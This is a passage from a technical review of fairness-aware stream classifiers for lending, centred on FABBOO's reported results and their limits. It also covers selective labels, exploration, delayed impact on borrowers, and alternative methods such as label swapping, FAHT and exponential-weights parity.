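The list has a more basic problem in lending, because it consists of refused applicants who would have repaid, and a lender cannot identify them. Checking statistical parity doesn't require true outcomes, but FABBOO needs those outcomes to restore parity. A version that sorted every rejected member of the group by score would not need them.

Like other methods that use group thresholds, FABBOO needs to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision. Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Continuous Fair SMOTE*, object that such methods may deliberately treat otherwise identical people differently because of a sensitive attribute. With $\theta = 0.38$, two applicants who differ only in their group get different decisions if they both score between 0.38 and 0.5.

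## How well online adjustment worked in tests

Iosifidis and colleagues tested FABBOO on nine datasets in 2021, using 20 trees, a score window of 2,000 cases and a tolerance of 0.0001. Two are census samples with income as the outcome. One of these is Adult, a version of the Census data that Fish and colleagues used, and the other is larger, with 299,285 people. Six more cover bank marketing, credit default, loan repayment, law school, COMPAS and New York police records, and the last is an artificial stream.

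The tests compared FABBOO with four other stream learners. OSBoost, the boosting method FABBOO builds on, ignores both fairness and class imbalance. C-SMOTE creates extra examples of the rarer outcome but also ignores fairness. The other two aim for statistical parity. One is the fairness-aware decision tree that found almost no felonies in the police records, and the other swaps some training labels in each chunk of 1,000 cases.

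FABBOO had the highest average balanced accuracy, 71.14%, and the smallest average parity gap, 0.66 percentage points. All the gaps are cumulative. The fairness-aware tree had an average gap of 6.28 points. Label swapping had an average gap of 19.81 points, larger than the plain booster's gap of about 8 points. C-SMOTE nearly matched FABBOO's balanced accuracy, at 70.17%, but its average gap was about 13 points.

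FABBOO did worse than its average on two of the nine datasets. Its gap was 1.8 points on COMPAS and 3.2 on the loan data, but a quarter of a point or less on the other seven.

### Adult and the loan stream

The table gives the Adult results, averaged over 10 random orderings of the data. The G-mean is the square root of the product of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so it is low if either rate is low. Kappa measures agreement with the true outcomes beyond what chance would produce.

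| Method | Balanced accuracy | G-mean | Kappa | True positive rate | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain booster | 73.9% | 71.1% | 52.9% | 53.7% | 17.8 |
| Fairness-aware tree | 73.1% | 70.1% | 51.0% | 52.5% | 16.8 |
| Label swapping | 72.9% | 70.0% | 50.6% | 52.4% | 23.7 |
| C-SMOTE | 78.1% | 78.1% | 47.9% | 80.0% | 32.4 |
| FABBOO without imbalance handling | 74.1% | 72.7% | 48.2% | 59.7% | 0.19 |
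| FABBOO with parity judged per chunk | 61.6% | 49.1% | 13.2% | 98.7% | 17.0 |
| FABBOO | 76.3% | 76.0% | 49.4% | 70.6% | 0.18 |

FABBOO practically eliminated an 18-point gap and still had higher balanced accuracy than the plain booster, but it did worse on other measures. It found many more of the high earners and also made more false positives, so its kappa is lower. About a quarter of the people in the data are high earners, so the rates in the table imply an ordinary accuracy of about 79% for FABBOO and 84% for the plain booster.

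FABBOO had its worst parity result on the loan data, which has 21,443 cases in their real order. It reduced the gap only from 5.6 points to 3.2, and its balanced accuracy was 66.9%, below the plain booster's 68.7%. C-SMOTE, which has no fairness correction, reached 69.2% with a gap of 3.6 points. The fairness-aware tree had a gap of only 0.3 points, in favour of the protected group, with a balanced accuracy of 65.6%. Iosifidis and colleagues don't explain why so much of FABBOO's gap remained. FABBOO probably lost accuracy because the outcomes in this stream are nearly balanced, so its reweighting had little to correct.

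They also ran a version of FABBOO that targets equal opportunity. Its average balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 71.13%, but its average gap was larger, at 1.03 points. They left out predictive equality because they expected it to behave like equal opportunity.

### Removing one part at a time

Iosifidis and colleagues built two cut-down versions of FABBOO to find out what each part contributes. One keeps the moving threshold but doesn't reweight the rarer outcome. Its average parity gap was still only 0.97 points, but its balanced accuracy fell to 64.45%. Balanced accuracy fell most where positive outcomes were rarest, from 74.1% to 58.3% on the law school data and from 81.8% to 67.9% on the bank data. On COMPAS, where the two outcomes are almost equally common, removing the reweighting made no difference.

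A test of the number of trees supports the conclusion that the threshold produces the parity and the reweighting produces most of the balanced accuracy. With a single tree, FABBOO predicted poorly on every dataset, but its parity gaps were already small. Going from one tree to ten raised balanced accuracy by 20% on the law school data and 18% on the bank data, but by only 2% on COMPAS and the loan data. The one-tree version has no imbalance correction, so part of this gain probably comes from the correction rather than from having more trees. Beyond ten trees, the results hardly changed, while the running time kept growing in proportion to the number of trees.

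Performance depends on the fading factor, which sets how much weight the index that controls the reweighting gives to past data. Iosifidis and colleagues varied this factor on artificial streams where the class imbalance was fixed, rising, falling or fluctuating. In the fixed stream, factors below 0.4 pushed the true positive rate under 60%. In the fluctuating stream, where the rarer outcome switched twice, very high factors also hurt performance because the index was slow to reflect the change. They recommend values between 0.5 and 0.9. The choice did not affect parity in the fixed stream.

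The other cut-down version measures parity over chunks of 1,000 cases instead of the whole stream. On Adult it left a gap of 0.17, about the same as the plain booster's, and its balanced accuracy fell to 61.6%. On the police data it flagged 99.88% of felonies, but its balanced accuracy was 50.05%, so it was flagging almost everyone. Iosifidis and colleagues conclude that short-term correction can't control discrimination that builds up over time.

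On Adult, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of measuring parity in chunks. That change should affect only the threshold for women, who are about 1,600 of the roughly 11,200 high earners in the data. To find 98.7% of all high earners, the chunk version must have accepted at least 98% of the high-earning men. FABBOO found 70.6% of all high earners, so it can't have accepted more than about 82% of the high-earning men. The two versions must therefore differ in some other way that affects men.

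### How long the window should be

The size of the score window determines how quickly the threshold can respond to a change in the population. Iosifidis and colleagues tested windows of 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 cases on artificial streams with three kinds of drift. They also varied the amount of bias over time to make the tests harder.

- In the sudden drift, the average feature values jumped once. Windows of 1,000 or more all gave the same results, because none of them had dropped the cases from before the jump by the end of the stream. Only the 500-case window had, and it gave the smallest parity gap.
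- In the gradual drift, the averages moved in small steps. The 500-case window adjusted fastest. Windows of 1,000 and 2,000 also discarded old cases in time, but windows of 5,000 and 10,000 did not, and their gaps were larger.
- In the recurring drift, the averages moved gradually and then returned to their original values. The results resembled those for gradual drift.

Longer windows gave better predictions, so choosing a window length means trading parity against accuracy. The evidence for the accuracy gain is thin, because the differences were small. Iosifidis and colleagues attribute the small differences to the simplicity of the artificial data. The window affects only the threshold, so a longer one may improve accuracy simply because its outdated threshold corrects less of the gap between groups.

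The main tests give little guidance on this choice. On Adult, for instance, the 2,000-case window never filled.

### What these datasets can show

Six of the nine datasets are not streams, so Iosifidis and colleagues shuffled them into a random order and fed them to the learners one case at a time. After shuffling, every stretch of the data is a random sample from the same population, so there is no drift. These six datasets test whether FABBOO can learn and correct its threshold in one pass, but not whether it can adapt to a changing population.

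Only the loan data, the police records and the artificial stream are ordered in time. On the artificial stream, which contains five changes in the feature averages, FABBOO kept the gap at 0.17 points. On the police records its gap was 0.02 points, but the plain booster's was only 0.75. The loan data is the only real time-ordered dataset where the plain booster had a substantial gap, and FABBOO closed less than half of it.

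In all nine tests, the true outcomes arrived immediately, even for the loans. The reported gaps are cumulative, so a small gap doesn't mean that the decisions were balanced in any particular period.

In three datasets the positive prediction is bad for the person. Iosifidis and colleagues list the positive outcome as reoffending in COMPAS, a missed payment in the credit default data and a felony in the police records. In the credit and police data, women are the protected group, and the plain booster gave men more positive predictions. Because FABBOO can only lower the protected group's threshold, it narrowed the gap by predicting that more women would default and classifying more women's cases as felonies. These results count as fairness gains in the averages, although they did not benefit any women.

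The COMPAS result is harder to interpret because at least one label is probably reversed. Iosifidis and colleagues list Black defendants as the protected group and report a gap of 27 points for the plain booster. By their definition, that would mean it predicted reoffending more often for White defendants. But Black defendants in this data reoffended more often, and classifiers trained on it normally predict reoffending more often for them. It is therefore unclear whether FABBOO labelled more White defendants as future reoffenders or more Black defendants as safe.

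### Later tests with FABBOO as a baseline

Researchers who proposed newer methods have since run FABBOO for comparison. Its small parity gaps held up, but its lead in accuracy did not.

*Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naïve Bayes* (Badar, Fisichella and colleagues, 2022) tested another method on eight of the same datasets. The method keeps running counts and averages of each feature and uses them to calculate the probability of each outcome. It had a smaller parity gap than FABBOO on all eight datasets and higher balanced accuracy on seven, including the police records (79.5% against 63.0%) and the loan data (77.5% against 67.9%).

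The same naive Bayes model reached 77.3% and 77.8% on those two streams without any fairness correction, so the correction doesn't explain the difference. FABBOO's main weakness there was its trees. The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because Badar and colleagues tuned its settings but ran FABBOO with the published ones.

FABBOO's balanced accuracy on the law school data was 66.3%, down from 74.1% in 2021, and its gap on the loan data was 0.9 points, down from 3.2. The loan data have a fixed order, so random shuffling can't explain the change in the gap. Vasileios Iosifidis, the first author of the FABBOO papers, is also an author of this paper, so the test isn't fully independent.

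Wang and colleagues reported larger parity gaps for FABBOO, between 0.02 and 0.09 on four datasets, and a smaller gap for their own resampling method on each. In their tests, FABBOO improved on a baseline trade-off between fairness and performance in 58% of cases, and their method did so in 79%. However, their results table appears to contain a mix-up. For the fairness-aware tree on the bank data, it gives a balanced accuracy of 0.73, a true positive rate of 0.52 and a gap of 0.16. These figures nearly match the tree's 2021 results on Adult (0.73, 0.52 and 0.17) but differ greatly from its 2021 results on the bank data (0.63, 0.28 and 0.02), which reappear almost exactly in the rows for a different credit dataset. The two papers also share an author, Wenbin Zhang, so this table adds little evidence about FABBOO.

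Amarasinghe, Pham and colleagues (2024), who had no connection to FABBOO, compared it with their own method in *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation for Fairness-Aware Self Adjusting Memory Classifiers in Data Streams*. Their method predicts from the most similar past cases and searches for feature weights that balance accuracy against parity. FABBOO was 1 to 9 points less accurate on all six datasets but had the smaller parity gap on five. On a Dutch census dataset, the gap was 27 points with their method and 0.06 with FABBOO.

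Amarasinghe and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy, which puts a learner that tries to detect the rarer outcome at a disadvantage. About 11% of customers in their bank data subscribed, so predicting "no" for everyone would be 89% accurate, higher than both FABBOO (87.1%) and their own method (88.2%). They also wrongly describe FABBOO as a technique for adding examples of the rarer outcome before training.

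Lammers and colleagues ran FABBOO with ten trees on the two census datasets and got parity gaps close to the others. The table shows FABBOO's results with statistical parity as the target.

| Test | Adult: balanced accuracy | Adult: gap (points) | Larger census: balanced accuracy | Larger census: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iosifidis and colleagues | 76.3% | 0.18 | 79.0% | 0.01 |
| Badar and colleagues | 75.1% | 0.22 | 81.5% | 0.13 |
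| Amarasinghe and colleagues | not reported | 0.33 | not reported | 0.07 |
| Lammers and colleagues | 76.8% | 0.19 | 80.3% | 0.06 |

Lammers and colleagues' own method, which adds artificial examples to groups that are too small, had higher balanced accuracy on both datasets (79.2% and 83.0%). But it left parity gaps of 21 and 9 points, so a lender that needs parity could not use it instead.

On Adult, the version of FABBOO that aimed for parity had an equal opportunity gap of 18.4 points. This gap and its other error rates imply that it found about 89% of high-earning women and 71% of high-earning men. The plain booster's gap in 2021 was about the same size, 19 points, but favoured men. When FABBOO aimed for equal opportunity instead, its equal opportunity gap was 1.8 points and its parity gap was 18.3 points.

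Another of their measures is how much predictions depend on a person's recorded sex when everything else about the person stays the same. On the Adult dataset, the parity version of FABBOO scored 30.3%, the equal opportunity version 8.5% and their own method 3.3%.

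## When outcomes are known only for accepted people

The datasets used to test FABBOO record everyone's true outcome, including the outcomes of people it rejected. A real lender sees repayment only from the people it lends to, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Waiting longer doesn't help, because a refused loan never has an outcome. Employers have the same problem, because they never see the work of applicants they turned down.

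### What a lender can calculate from its borrowers

The fictional lender with 1,500 applicants accepts everyone who scores at least 0.5. It lends to 700 people outside the protected group, of whom 500 repay, and 200 people in the group, of whom 140 repay. The table compares the rates the lender would calculate from these borrowers with the true rates.

| Measure | Borrowers only: others | Borrowers only: protected | All applicants: others | All applicants: protected |
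|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who repay | 71% | 70% | 60% | 46% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 83% | 61% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 100% | 50% | 22% |

Every borrower is someone the lender accepted, so both error rates are 100% whatever the thresholds are. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal opportunity gap among accepted people is always zero. Here the real gap is 22 points. FABBOO's formula for missing acceptances fails in the same way, giving $140 \times 500/500 - 140 = 0$, and the window of wrongly rejected people from which FABBOO takes the new threshold stays empty.

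Statistical parity avoids this problem because it depends only on the lender's own decisions, but the problem can still affect the scores behind those decisions. A lender that accepts overrated applicants learns of the mistake when they default, but it never learns that it underrated applicants it refused. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, show that a lender that starts from biased data and always follows its own rule can end up with thresholds that are too high, and so accept too few people from minority groups.

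### Bounding or guessing the missing outcomes

Without further assumptions, the lender can only put limits on the gap. The protected group's true positive rate is 32% (140 out of 440) if all 300 of its refused members would have repaid, and 100% if none would have. The rate for the other applicants is between 62.5% and 100%. The gap could be anything from 68 percentage points against the protected group to about 38 in its favour.

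Limits like these can still support a test. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers accuracy, which the lender doesn't know, alongside statistical parity, a fairness measure it does know. The test checks whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the current algorithm as accurate as possible for its level of fairness. If none would, the lender could improve one measure without worsening the other, whatever the refused applicants would have done.

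The lender could instead predict the missing outcomes and treat the predictions as data. Suppose its predictions for refused applicants are 10 points too optimistic in both groups. It would then estimate true positive rates of 79% and 54%, a gap of about 25 points instead of 22, and base rates of 63% and 52%, a gap of 11 points instead of 14. The same error in both groups distorts the comparison because the lender refuses 60% of the protected group and 30% of the others, so it predicts twice as large a share of outcomes for the protected group.

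Valdrighi and colleagues express this as a formula. Let $r_g$ be the share of group $g$ that the lender refuses and $\epsilon_g$ the average error of its predictions for those people. For the gap in base rates,

$$\text{estimated gap} = \text{true gap} + (r_1\epsilon_1 - r_0\epsilon_0).$$

The true gap is at most $\omega$ if the estimated gap and the term in brackets are each within $\omega/2$. The lender can't observe $\epsilon_g$, but it can estimate it by giving extra weight to borrowers who resemble the people it refuses. This requires that everyone it might refuse had some chance of a loan earlier. A fixed threshold gives the people below it no chance, so the lender has to accept some of them deliberately.

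### Accepting people in order to learn

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, worked out how much is lost through such exploration. A total of $T$ applicants arrive one at a time from a fixed but unknown population, and the lender learns the outcome only for those it accepts. For every applicant, not just on average, the lender must use a decision rule that keeps the gap in false positive rates between groups within a limit. The gap is measured over the whole population, including the people the lender refuses. The same analysis applies to false negative rates, and limiting the gap in those gives equal opportunity in the sense used here.

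1. The lender accepts everyone for roughly the first $\sqrt{T}$ applicants. This satisfies the fairness limit automatically, because both groups have a rate of 100%.
2. It uses these complete records to find the rules whose gap is within the limit plus a small slack. It needs to consider only single classifiers and lotteries between two of them.
3. For the remaining applicants it chooses among these rules, moving towards the ones that make fewer errors. It still accepts or refuses a few applicants at random, so that it keeps learning about all of them.

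The result bounds regret, the number of extra errors compared with the best rule that meets the original limit. The bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and the slack shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$. With a million applicants, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means about 1,000 exploratory loans, 1,000 extra errors and a slack of 3 percentage points. The slack is the sampling error from 1,000 records, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, as it does for any fitted threshold. A lender that wants a slack of 1 point needs about 10,000 exploratory loans and should expect about 10,000 extra errors.

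Bechavod and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off. They construct two almost identical populations and two classifiers, each wrong about a quarter of the time. Only the first classifier is fair in one population, and only the second is fair in the other. With a permitted gap of $\gamma$, the lender needs on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ applicants to tell which population it faces. Until then, it can't rely on either classifier without risking exceeding that gap, so it must often accept everyone or refuse everyone, and both policies are wrong half the time. If $\gamma = T^{-\alpha}$, the number of extra errors is at least proportional to $T^{2\alpha}$, which matches what their algorithm achieves.

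The guarantee holds only if the population does not drift, since drift would make the early records out of date. Regret also counts a default and a lost customer equally. Few lenders would accept every applicant for any length of time, including those almost certain to default.

Yang and colleagues limit that last cost. Their lender sometimes accepts people below the threshold, but only down to a lower bound, and it adjusts both the bound and how often it does this as its estimates improve. Suppose the fictional lender gives loans to one in ten of the applicants who score 0.4 and to nobody who scores 0.2. In the protected group that means 15 loans, of which about 6 are repaid. Counting each repayment ten times, the lender infers 60 repayers at that score. It then estimates true positive rates of 86% and 70%, a gap of 16 points. That is much closer than zero to the true gap of 22 points, but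 still too low because the lender never observes the repayers at 0.2.

They also suggest using small loans as a trial. The lender loses less when a small loan goes wrong, but the test is less reliable, since someone who repays a small sum may still default on a large one. They find that full-size exploratory loans correct the bias faster but, under certain conditions, cost more. They prove that bounded exploration works when each score distribution has a single peak.

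Valdrighi and colleagues combined prediction with exploration and tested the result in a simulated loan market built from real credit scores. Four learning algorithms that ignored fairness or measured it only on accepted people ended with equal opportunity gaps between 0.30 and 0.41. The new method's gap was 0.03, compared with 0.05 for an algorithm that had access to every true outcome. The fairness reduced profit. Each lender started with 1,000 units of money, and the new method finished with 1,246, compared with about 1,625 for an algorithm that optimized only for profit. In a simulation of school admissions, where the target was equal qualification in both groups, no method reduced the gap to the intended 0.05.

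### Late outcomes are an easier problem

Research on data streams has mostly dealt with outcomes that arrive late. Prati and de Faria distinguish when a case's outcome arrives from whether anyone checks it at all. If a lender checks a random sample, the missing outcomes don't differ systematically from the known ones, but if its own decisions determine which outcomes it sees, the known cases are a biased sample. A survey they discuss assumes the learner doesn't influence which outcomes arrive, which excludes lending, but their own framework covers that case.

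Delays in learning outcomes can be fairly harmless on their own. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tests a method that chooses among several fair classifiers over 50,000 decisions. Average delays of up to 1,000 decisions raised its accuracy regret by at most 0.05 points. Awad and Sengar describe how to evaluate a model under such delays. Each case waits in a queue until its outcome arrives, and the evaluator then scores the prediction the model made when the case first appeared.

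### What a loan does to the borrower

Defaulting worsens a borrower's credit record and repaying improves it, so moving a threshold changes the scores that the lender will see next time, an effect the discussion so far has left out. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) examined whether the protected group ends up better off.

In their model a borrower's score rises by $c_+$ points after repayment and falls by $c_-$ after a default. If the chance of repayment is $\rho$, the expected change is

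$$\Delta = c_+\,\rho - c_-(1-\rho).$$

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* uses a gain of 75 credit-score points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default, so a loan raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If a default loses the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. A lender that maximizes profit therefore doesn't lower a group's expected average score. It also refuses people whose chance of repayment is between 67% and 80%, although a loan would raise their expected scores.

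The outcome curve plots a group's average change in score against its acceptance rate. Suppose a group has five equal parts with repayment chances of 90%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, and the lender accepts the safest first.

| Accepted | Repayment chance of the last fifth accepted | Their expected change | Group's average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12 |
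| 60% | 60% | −15 | +9 |
| 80% | 50% | −37.5 | +1.5 |
| 100% | 40% | −60 | −10.5 |

The profit-maximizing lender stops at 20%. Going to 40% helps the group. At 60% or 80% the group's average still rises, but by less than at 20%, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 100% the average falls, which they call active harm.

A parity rule's position on this curve depends on the other group. The smaller the protected group, the closer the common acceptance rate is to the one the lender would choose for the other group alone, because adjusting a smaller group loses less profit. SDB and FABBOO's parity rule are the extreme case because they move only the protected group's threshold.

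Equal opportunity is not reliably safer than parity. Liu and colleagues found conditions under which each one harms the protected group while the other helps it. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the protected group if that group already had the higher true positive rate.

They then applied the model to Black and White consumers in the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the lender four times the profit on a good loan, parity lowered the average score of the Black group. Equal opportunity gave about the same change as maximizing profit. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the rules lowered it.

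These results assume that the lender measures scores correctly. If the lender underestimates the protected group's scores, it already lends to too few of the group's members, so a fairness rule is less likely to make it lend to too many. Liu and colleagues also describe a more direct approach, which chooses the threshold that raises the group's average score most within a limit on lost profit. This approach doesn't compare the group with the other one, but it requires a good forecast of how loans affect people.

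### Qualification in the long run

Liu and colleagues study a single round of decisions. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) models repeated rounds until each group's qualification rate, the share able to repay, stabilizes. In each round, a person's chance of being qualified next time depends on whether they are qualified now and on the lender's decision. Acceptance may give people resources and encouragement (the "leg-up" effect) or remove their reason to try (the "lack of motivation" effect).

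For example, suppose 90% of qualified people stay qualified after a loan and 70% after a refusal, while 40% of unqualified people become qualified after a loan and 20% after a refusal. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, the qualified share of the group settles at 63%. Lowering the threshold so that the rates become 90% and 40% raises this share to 70%. If the loan and refusal percentages are swapped, so that people are more likely to be qualified after a refusal, the same change in threshold lowers the share from 58% to 53%.

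Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for groups that have the same features when equally qualified but respond differently to decisions. Both parity and equal opportunity narrow the long-run gap if the leg-up effect dominates and widen it if lack of motivation dominates. If the groups' features differ, a fairness rule can also create a gap between groups that would otherwise have ended up equal. The rates sometimes never settle, and in simulations with the COMPAS data they oscillated in 29% of the cases where lack of motivation dominated.

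Their loan simulation used the same credit scores as Liu and colleagues, but its results were more favorable to parity, which generally brought the groups closer together. The two models differ in how they treat borrowers who default. In Liu's, a default lowers the borrower's credit score by 150 points. This simulation assumes a "leg-up" effect, in which an unqualified person who gets a loan is more likely to become qualified than one who doesn't. To choose between the models, a lender would need to know what actually happens to people who default.

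Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study when fairness rules also benefit the lender. A first loan to an applicant at the break-even point earns nothing on average. The next loan is profitable if the applicant repays, and after a default the lender refuses the next application and loses nothing further. So whenever repayment improves applicants' prospects, the lender gains by accepting slightly more people than it would if it considered only the current loan. In this model, a rule that helps the worse-off group without lowering either group's acceptance rate can be better for both the lender and that group than ignoring fairness. If a rule may also lower the better-off group's acceptance rate, the lender benefits only if it gains more on one group than it loses on the other.

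The lender can also gain when borrowers are harmed. If it measures its gain by accuracy instead of profit, a default helps it, because someone with a ruined score is easy to classify correctly next time. Equal opportunity can be misleading as a fairness measure because it counts only refused people who would have repaid. A group's result can therefore improve because refusals have left fewer of its members able to repay.

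### Simulated borrowers, real scores

These studies take a real set of scores, usually the 2003 credit data, and apply an assumed rule for how people change. None of them followed real borrowers after a lender changed its thresholds. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves a score unchanged, and they expect the wider economy to matter more than lending decisions over long periods. Zhang and colleagues assume that the ways people respond never change and that the lender knows each applicant's chance of repaying, which a lender cannot learn when it has selective labels.

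*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) replaces the assumed rule with records of what happened to people after an existing classifier's decisions, such as their later savings. Collecting these records takes years of follow-up, and they can't show how a loan would have affected people whom the old classifier always refused. The field evidence Zhang and colleagues cite comes from group lending, where training and good leadership among borrowers improved repayment. It suggests lenders can strengthen the leg-up effect, but it doesn't test a change of threshold.

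## Other ways to keep a stream fair, and how to notice when parity is lost

FABBOO trains its trees on the stream as it arrives and corrects their decisions afterwards. Other methods act earlier, by changing the training cases, the learning algorithm or the features given to a trained model. Most need more access to the model than threshold adjustment does, and nearly all need true outcomes for everyone, which a lender doesn't have.

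### Changing the cases the model learns from

Iosifidis, Tran and Ntoutsi (2019), in *Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification*, correct the data in chunks of 1,000 cases.

1. The current model predicts the outcomes in a new chunk, and the method measures the parity gap in those predictions.
2. If the gap exceeds a tolerance, the method calculates how many labels to swap in each group.
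3. A second model, trained on the chunk, ranks the cases. Members of the protected group with negative labels and the highest scores get positive labels, and an equal number of other people with positive labels and the lowest scores get negative ones.
4. The main model learns from the corrected chunk.

With $N_0$ and $A_0$ for the number of other applicants and acceptances, and $N_1$ and $A_1$ for the protected group, the number of swaps is

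$$M = \frac{A_0 N_1 - A_1 N_0}{N_0 + N_1}.$$

If the model accepts 360 of 600 other applicants and 160 of 400 protected ones, $M$ is 48. Moving 48 acceptances to the protected group would bring both groups to a 52% acceptance rate and leave the total unchanged. But $M$ is calculated from the model's predictions, while the swaps change recorded labels. The corrected labels reach exact parity only if the gap in acceptance rates is the same in the labels as in the predictions. Even then, the model's next predictions may not reach parity.

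The effect therefore depends on the learner. On the Census data, with a learner that predicts from the ten most similar cases in the previous chunk, the gap fell from 19% to 4% and accuracy dropped by almost 1%. With naive Bayes, the method failed to remove the gap. On an artificial stream with 20 changes in the population, most of the uncorrected learners recovered their accuracy, but some still ended with a larger gap than the data contained.

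Lammers and colleagues' method, CFSMOTE, adds cases instead of altering labels. It keeps a window of recent cases for each of the four combinations of group and outcome. When a combination falls below a minimum share of the cases (24.5% in the tests), the method creates artificial ones by placing new points between a real case and one of its nearest neighbours. Drift detectors shorten the window when the mix of outcomes or groups changes. Before the model trains on any case, real or artificial, the method switches the recorded sex and discards the case if the prediction changes.

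The user doesn't have to specify which group is disadvantaged. On Adult, Lammers and colleagues compared this method with C-SMOTE, which balances only the outcomes. The equal opportunity gap fell from 12.2 points to 3.0 and the parity gap from 30.8 to 20.2, while balanced accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.1%. The remaining parity gap is close to the 19.5 points in the data. Balancing the four combinations stops the model from using sex itself to predict income, but men and women still differ on other features, so their acceptance rates differ too.

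### Building parity into the learner

An ordinary Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows from a stream, splits a branch on the feature that most reduces uncertainty about the outcome. This reduction is the feature's information gain. The tree waits to split until it has seen enough cases to be confident that the best feature really is the best. Zhang and Ntoutsi (2019), in *FAHT*, multiply the information gain by a fairness gain:

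$$\text{fairness gain} = |D| - \sum_v \frac{n_v}{n}\,|D_v|.$$

Here $D$ is the parity gap in the recorded outcomes of the $n$ cases at the branch, and $D_v$ is the gap among the $n_v$ cases that would go down sub-branch $v$. Suppose the gap is 20 points, and splitting on age leaves an average gap of 8 points while splitting on capital gains leaves 19. If the information gains are 0.05 for age and 0.10 for capital gains, the products are 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006 and 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the tree chooses age, although capital gains predict income better. On Adult, the ordinary tree split first on capital gains and the fairness-aware tree on age.

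On that data, the parity gap fell from 22.6 to 16.3 points, and accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.8%. On the larger census dataset, the gap fell from 6.8 to 3.2 points, and accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.3%. The paper reports this accuracy loss as 8.20%, but its figures give 0.82%. Only about 6% of people in that dataset have high incomes, so a tree that rejected everyone would be about 94% accurate.

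A split can also have a high fairness gain and still make decisions less equal. Suppose 60% of the other applicants at a branch repay, compared with 40% of the protected group. A feature separates a strong sub-branch, where 80% of both groups repay, from a weak one, where 20% of both do. Neither sub-branch has a gap, so the split has the maximum fairness gain. But two thirds of the other applicants are in the strong sub-branch, compared with one third of the protected group. If the tree accepts only the applicants there, the acceptance rates are 67% and 33%, a wider gap than the original 20 points.

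Badar and colleagues' naive Bayes method adjusts the counts of positive and negative outcomes in each group when the cumulative parity gap exceeds a tolerance. If the protected group is behind, it moves 0.1% of that group's negative count into its positive count and 0.1% of the other group's positive count into its negative count. If the protected group is ahead, it does the reverse, whereas FABBOO does nothing.

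Suppose the protected group has 100 positive and 900 negative outcomes, and the other group has 500 and 1,500. After 100 such steps, the counts are about 186 and 814 for the protected group and 452 and 1,548 for the other group. If a naive Bayes model takes its starting odds from these counts, every protected applicant's odds of a positive prediction double, and everyone else's fall by about an eighth. Adjusting the counts therefore has the same effect as adjusting both groups' thresholds, in this case lowering the protected group's from 0.5 to about 0.33 and raising the other group's to about 0.53.

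In tests on Adult, Badar and colleagues found that smaller steps gave higher balanced accuracy but closed the gap more slowly. Steps of 1% eliminated the gap almost at once, with a balanced accuracy of 75.1%. With steps of 0.1%, the gap took about 20,000 cases to settle, nearly half the stream, and balanced accuracy was 78.6%. With steps of 0.01%, balanced accuracy was 79.9%, but the gap was still falling when the data ran out. The complete method, which uses 0.1% steps and corrects for class imbalance, reduced the gap from 38.9 points to 0.045.

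### Parity at every decision, with a limit on losses

None of these methods guarantees parity or a limit on how much accuracy is lost. *Fairness with Exponential Weights* (Pasteris, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) proves both guarantees for a setting where applicants fall into a limited number of types and the lender knows how common each type is in each group. The method runs a separate copy of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, for each group. Hedge keeps a weight on every candidate decision rule and shrinks the weights of rules that lead to losses.

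Before each decision, the method adjusts the probabilities that the copies propose.

1. It averages each group's acceptance probabilities over its types. Say they come to 60% for the other applicants and 40% for the protected group.
2. It adds the 20-point shortfall to the acceptance probability of every type in the protected group. The others are 20 points short on refusals, so it adds 20 points to their refusal probabilities.
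3. The probabilities now add up to more than one. The method divides them all by 1.4, one plus the two shortfalls, and splits what is left over equally between acceptance and refusal.

Both groups end up with a 50% acceptance rate. The adjustment is random and ignores merit, much like random relabelling. A protected applicant whom the group's copy would certainly refuse now has a 21% chance of a loan, and one whom it would certainly accept has a 93% chance. But the method also counts the gap as a loss when it updates the weights, so the copies learn to propose more equal rates and less random adjustment is needed.

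Regret, measured against the best fixed rule that satisfies parity, provably grows no faster than the square root of the number of decisions. For two groups, 100 types and a million applicants, the bound with the best settings is about 94,000, or about 0.09 per decision, where a single decision can lose at most 1. The actual loss could be much smaller, but the main text has no experiments to test this.

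If the lender doesn't know how common each type of applicant is, it can use the applicants seen so far. Its current rule must then accept the same share of each group when applied to all those applicants. Unlike FABBOO's cumulative parity, this doesn't require the lender to make up for old decisions. The method also needs only the loss from the decision the lender actually made. A lender could count a default as 1, a repaid loan as 0 and any refusal as a fixed amount in between, so it would never need to know whether refused applicants would have repaid.

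### Changing the inputs to a finished model

*AdapFair* (Huang, Tang and Chang, 2024) leaves the classifier unchanged and transforms the features before they reach it. The transformation is a normalizing flow, a neural network made of reversible steps, so it doesn't discard information. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the classifier's prediction error on the transformed data and the distance between the two groups' score distributions. If that distance is zero, the groups have equal acceptance rates at every threshold, so changing the threshold later doesn't break parity. When the data shift, the user retrains only the transformation.

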